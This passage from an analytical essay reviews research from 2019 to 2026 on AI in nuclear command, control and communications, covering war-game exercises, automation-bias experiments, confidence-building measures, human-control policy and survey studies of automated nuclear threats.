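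This distinction gives engineers part of the criterion that was missing in 2019, because the same network can be acceptable in one role and dangerous in the other. It also fits dual phenomenology, where one sensor's alarm is only a suggestion to check. But during a real attack warning, with six minutes to decide, there may be no time to investigate a suggestion, and officers may treat it as a finding.

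### What the exercise can and can't show

Wehsener and colleagues don't say how many people played, and they report no measured effects. They say the size of the gap between trust in humans and trust in machines deserves more study. They refer readers to an appendix for the full design of the exercise, but the appendix contains only proposals for confidence-building measures, so another team couldn't repeat the exercise from the report.

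The exercise had no comparison group that faced the crisis without AI. The level of conflict and the role of AI both changed between scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether players were reacting to the technology or to the crisis. Wehsener and colleagues acknowledge that the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which questions to ask. Many real crisis meetings would not include such people, so leaders may be less skeptical than the players were.

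An exercise like this can reveal concerns and misunderstandings its designers hadn't thought of, but not how often they would occur or whether AI makes nuclear war more likely.

### Paths to escalation

Wehsener and colleagues noted that earlier research had left open what the pathways to escalation look like. Their own study describes several:

- **A race to deploy.** A state fears that its adversary will gain an advantage from AI, so it cuts testing short. The adversary does the same, and both end up with less reliable systems.
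- **Corrupted data.** An attacker poisons the data that leaders depend on. They may act on a false picture or, if they suspect the attack, stop believing accurate information and fail to decide at all.
- **Doubts about communications.** Commanders lose confidence that their links will survive and feel pressure to use their weapons while they can.
- **Machine speed.** Automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can intervene. The report compares such a "flash war" to the sudden stock market crashes that trading algorithms have caused.

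These four paths improve on the 2019 essay because each includes a human or political step between the fault and the escalation. But they are still sketches, since the exercise didn't follow any of them from beginning to end, and Wehsener and colleagues don't estimate which is most likely. Corrupted data looks the most plausible of the four for supporting systems, because it requires neither an automated launch nor a machine that acts on its own.

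### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps that make rivals' behavior easier to understand and predict, often without a binding treaty. Wehsener and colleagues favored them because they saw considerable obstacles to full arms control for AI. They sorted the participants' proposals into four kinds and arranged each on a scale of effort and international cooperation.

| Kind of measure | A modest version | An ambitious version |
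|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | An official says the country will not build an AI dead hand | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement on limits |
| Safety standards | A country commits to its own testing standards for nuclear systems | States agree on common standards, with inspections |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an AI incident | Leaders discuss the incident on a multilateral hotline |
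| Education and shared knowledge | A department arranges briefings by AI experts | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

Limits on use are the hardest to check because satellites can't detect the software in a command post the way they can count missile silos. Participants suggested "zero-knowledge" reviews, which use a mathematical technique to prove that a program has some property without revealing the program. Using this technique on a complete military system would be much harder than on a single algorithm, and a state could still show inspectors one program and run another.

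The players noticed a dilemma in shared testing standards. The United States benefits if a rival's warning system raises fewer false alarms, but advice on testing could also help the rival build better weapons. A hotline mostly avoids this problem. Leaders can use it to question a warning whatever caused it, without first agreeing on what counts as AI. But a leader who suspects an attack may not believe the other side's reassurance.

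### Distrust and automation bias

The players' distrust seems to contradict the common worry that AI in NC3 could lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, fears that this bias could make a future Petrov less likely to suspect an error. The players raised this concern too, even as they discounted the machines' advice.

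In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how people respond to such advice. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education who had done the same task in 2022.

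On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust. The 516 cadet trials are close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch.

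The experiment suggests another explanation for the distrust in the 2023 exercise. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a human or a machine made no significant difference. The IST players had repeatedly asked for accuracy statistics and test results. They may have distrusted the fictional systems because they had no evidence that the systems worked, which would be good judgment rather than prejudice against machines.

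Conditions in both studies differed greatly from those in a warning center. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how automation bias would turn a network's false negative into a missed attack.

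Experience could also affect how much people trust a system. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An early-warning network might run for years without an obvious mistake, and officers who had worked with it throughout could trust it much more than players trusted a fictional system they were using for the first time. Horowitz expects roughly the opposite, that people will be overconfident in a new technology at first and later trust it too little, but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet on AI in nuclear systems.

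Distrusting a machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hays uses the same case to warn about automation that leaves people too little time to think. The two readings are compatible, since a hurried crew can wrongly reject a computer's output as easily as wrongly accept it. If a warning network correctly identified an apparent missile as harmless, a president who distrusted the network would be more likely to launch.

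## The essay's claims in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 exercise had put its players in a single fictional crisis. On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held a broader workshop in Washington on how AI might change NC3 over the next five years. More than 60 people attended, according to *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, the booklet of scenarios they worked from. IST's account of the day, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), names as participants a former head of Strategic Command, a Pentagon director of NC3, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

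IST built the scenarios from two uncertainties: how far AI will enter NC3 around the world, and how strong the international norms on its use will be. Together they give four imagined worlds:

| | Stronger norms | Weaker norms |
|---|---|---|
| More AI in NC3 | *AI Stability Zone*: near misses frighten states into shared rules, which forbid AI to change or recommend nuclear targets | *AI Arms Race*: AI updates target lists in real time, and states have no common safety standards |
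| Less AI in NC3 | *Human-Controlled Stability*: states limit AI to jobs such as logistics and maintenance | *Asymmetric Instability*: the United States and China hold back, but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea don't |

The last of the four worlds doesn't quite fit the category of low AI use, because use there is uneven. It also raises the question of whether cautious states would stay cautious if their rivals didn't, which mostly doesn't come up in the other three.

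For each world, groups listed the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. They then discussed how AI would affect strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising the list of targets as new intelligence arrives). IST used the worlds as prompts for discussion rather than forecasts, gave them no probabilities, and asked participants not to "fight the scenario".

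In *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (December 2025), IST concluded that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. It also concluded that policymakers, officers and engineers urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3 to test decision-support tools under pressure, and that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, much less in NC3. IST doesn't say how many participants agreed with each conclusion.

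Reiner concluded that NC3 operators were "not inclined to build in powerful new technical capabilities" because they didn't trust those capabilities or the quality of the data. Reiner still expected AI to "seep into" warning, intelligence fusion, message routing and planning over time.

### What counts as new AI

IST also wrote two primers for the workshop and published them in July and September 2025. In the September primer, Mishra and Reiner contrast narrow AI, which does one bounded task, with newer, more general tools that can plan, reason and carry out long tasks by themselves. These newer tools are roughly what they mean by "novel" AI. They deliberately leave out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Deep learning, which was the new technology in the 2019 essay, now appears in their discussion of narrow AI.

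The definition is a little confusing, because Mishra and Reiner also say the workshop focused on narrow AI. They think the AI in NC3 so far is narrow. Their examples of newer systems come from outside NC3, such as financial research at Goldman Sachs and a Ukrainian battlefield map that combines drone footage with other data.

The expected uses of AI changed more than the definition, moving much closer to the launch decision. The examples Reiner and Wehsener named in 2019 were all communications equipment. Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures, recognizing mobile missile launchers in satellite images, and searching diplomatic messages for signs of escalation. In the July primer, Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in strategic warning and decision support, and secondarily in adaptive targeting.

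Some of the evidence is as weak as it was in 2019. Saltini and colleagues think the next version of a Navy data link will probably include AI. They infer this from its specifications and from official statements about what the military wants, but acknowledge that the contractor doesn't mention AI. As with the 93 systems, this evidence shows where AI might fit, but not that anyone has decided to use it.

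### The second phase

In December 2025 IST announced a second phase of the project, led by Mishra, with an executive committee and four working groups on competition between states, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. IST wants the groups to produce recommendations for the Pentagon, other nuclear-armed states and AI companies, and hopes to establish standards for testing. The project has therefore grown well beyond the American systems covered in the 2019 essay. In the September 2026 podcast episode *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed all nine nuclear-armed states.

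Cortino (2026) reports in *IST at STRATCOM* that IST staff discussed "emerging findings" at Strategic Command's deterrence symposium in summer 2026. That September IST opened the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, which now houses the project.

### Integration

Reiner and Wehsener were right that the military would want AI in NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to move toward adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". In 2019, none of the designers Reiner and Wehsener had spoken with reported any such plan.

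Progress has been slower than this enthusiasm suggests. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 article on the risks and benefits of nuclear AI and find that the subject is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Work on NC3 continues in areas such as cybersecurity. This narrows the essay's claim that integration was inevitable, because a military can adopt AI quickly in other areas and still leave its nuclear systems until later.

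IST's Human-Controlled Stability scenario includes the worry that AI could gradually enter NC3 through cyber defense, a seemingly safe place to start, before anyone understood the consequences. For example, a program might mistake a valid message for an attack and block it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan went further than Scharre and Depp. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes, or with NORAD's Pathfinder program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise.

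Part of the disagreement is about definitions. "Nuclear enterprise" is a broader term than NC3, and Shanahan may not count a tool that only prepares information as direct integration. Early warning is already semi-automated, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, so there is no clear moment when AI "enters" it.

Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is being integrated. They cite partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. These partnerships are weaker evidence than Cotton's testimony, because the laboratories do research and design weapons but don't run the warning and communications network. One of the partnerships was also partly an evaluation of the risks of Anthropic's model.

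### Outside expertise

The case for bringing in AI experts is stronger than it was in 2019. Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command needed data scientists with AI expertise. IST has also begun to teach nuclear specialists about AI. Murphy (2026), in *Two Black Boxes*, describes the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area and argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields.

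But outside experts may have interests of their own. Between April and July 2026, IST surveyed 111 national security experts for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, they worried that depending on the AI industry's expertise leaves the government open to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The report also found that the government can't verify leading AI companies' claims.

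IST's own work shows how hard it is to keep the roles apart. Scale AI, which has military customers, sent its head of growth for defense to speak at the dinner before the workshop, and two of its employees commented on the research for the September primer. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, also reviewed the primer, which provides some balance. Reiner and Wehsener had asked for people who understand AI safety and security, and the survey suggests that some of those people should also have no commercial interest in the technology.

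### Human control as policy

Official policy on the launch decision has moved toward the essay's position. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to always keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons employment, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted. Cotton's 2025 statement applies this commitment to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use.

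The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and briefings. But the promise doesn't guarantee much of a check, since an officer who approves a single combined verdict also counts as in the loop.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it "a valuable first step". The statement is nonbinding, and as with other limits on software, neither country can easily check that the other is complying.

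Follow-up has been limited. Shanahan notes that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and the accompanying executive orders don't address further AI talks with China. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that US policy presents AI as a race to win and doesn't explain how civilian and military AI policies apply to nuclear command. The government has not rescinded the Biden administration's declaration on responsible military use of AI, but this is less significant because, according to Shanahan, the drafters removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons before publishing it.

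SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that states broadly agree on retaining human control but differ on how to approach it. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in Arms Control Today in November 2026, calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Biden–Xi statement supports Reiner and Wehsener's rejection of a dead hand but gives no guidance on the supporting systems that were their main subject.

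### Supporting roles and the launch decision

Reiner and Wehsener hoped the military could explore AI in supporting systems while keeping it away from the launch order. Shanahan mainly argues that this is harder than it sounds, because much of what a president knows in a crisis comes from outside NC3.

Suppose an image-recognition program produces a report that an adversary's mobile missiles are leaving their bases. An analyst uses a language model to summarize that report with twenty others, and the summary goes into a briefing. Nobody mentions the AI because neither tool is part of the nuclear system. The president then makes a fully human decision based on information that two AI programs shaped, even if NC3 itself contains no deep learning.

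Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. Even a complete list of NC3 systems would leave out those networks and sensors, which is a serious problem for the essay's method of counting candidate systems. Shanahan wants studies that map such indirect influences, and a rule requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

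In September 2025, Shanahan also considered language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their reasoning is still hard to inspect and there is still very little real data on nuclear crises. Disclosure would be useful however good the models become, because it would let a leader see which reports might share the same mistake.

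*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) takes a more favorable view. Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, also thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. In peacetime, analysts would have time to check a model's suggestions. The danger Shanahan describes would come later, if those suggestions became assumptions in a war plan and nobody remembered their source.

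*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) is closer to the essay's approach. Lin used a chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons, and found that the several hundred results were mostly negative about using AI in nuclear operations, strategy and command. The search left out the US military's views and AI's uses in arms control, so it probably made opinion look more negative than it was. Lin accepts that the fears have some basis but favors weighing drawbacks against benefits, while preserving human judgment in critical decisions. Reiner and Wehsener also wanted to judge AI by where it is used.

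The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that human judgment may not be enough, because it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI's assessments or need AI to keep up with events it has sped up. So the essay's separation holds for the authority to launch, but not for warning and decision support.

### Verification and fail-safe reviews

The essay's doubts about verification and validation have held up best. It raised them as a question in 2019, and by 2025 IST's workshop had concluded that no credible framework existed. Mishra and Reiner still list reliable resistance to adversarial attacks and "truly trustworthy reasoning" among the unsolved technical problems. Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and considers war games necessary but insufficient. A military that put deep learning into NC3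 today would therefore have no accepted standard for deciding whether it was safe, although this doesn't prove that verification is impossible.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Independent reviewers would regularly search nuclear weapons, and the systems around them, for flaws that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launch. AI casts doubt on three assumptions that earlier reviews may have made: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately.

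If adequate testing is impossible, a review can't certify a network as safe either. But it could show where AI is used, which reports depend on the same model, and whether officers have another way to check a warning. It could also cover the intelligence tools outside NC3 that worry Shanahan. A periodic review would go out of date quickly if contractors replaced their models every few months, so a government would probably also need a smaller review whenever an important model changed.

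### Automation as a threat

The 2019 dispute concerned a dead hand that would guarantee retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) studied whether an aggressor could use one for blackmail. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up some of the ability to back out, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The other side may then find the threat more believable and give way.

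They tested this in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each person in the two public surveys read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) in the third read both in random order.

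| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out an automated threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Support for defying the threat 9 points lower | No significant difference |

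In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying Putin in each version. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the effect on willingness to back down was no longer significant. Among MPs, the nine-point drop is a net change of about ten people.

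Neither of the two main effects appeared in all three samples. In an August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and made people more willing to back down, which is a simpler account than their results support. The MPs' answers also don't fit the theory well. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so something other than greater credibility must have made them more cautious. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

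Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government might have no such confirmation. An automated threat would be as hard to check as a promise of human control, so bluffing would be easy. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even some chance that the system is real could make the threat more frightening.

They don't recommend building a dead hand, and the public's fear of accidents supports the essay's case against one. But their results cast doubt on the idea that the danger is enough to deter every state from building one, because that danger is what would make the threat effective. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.
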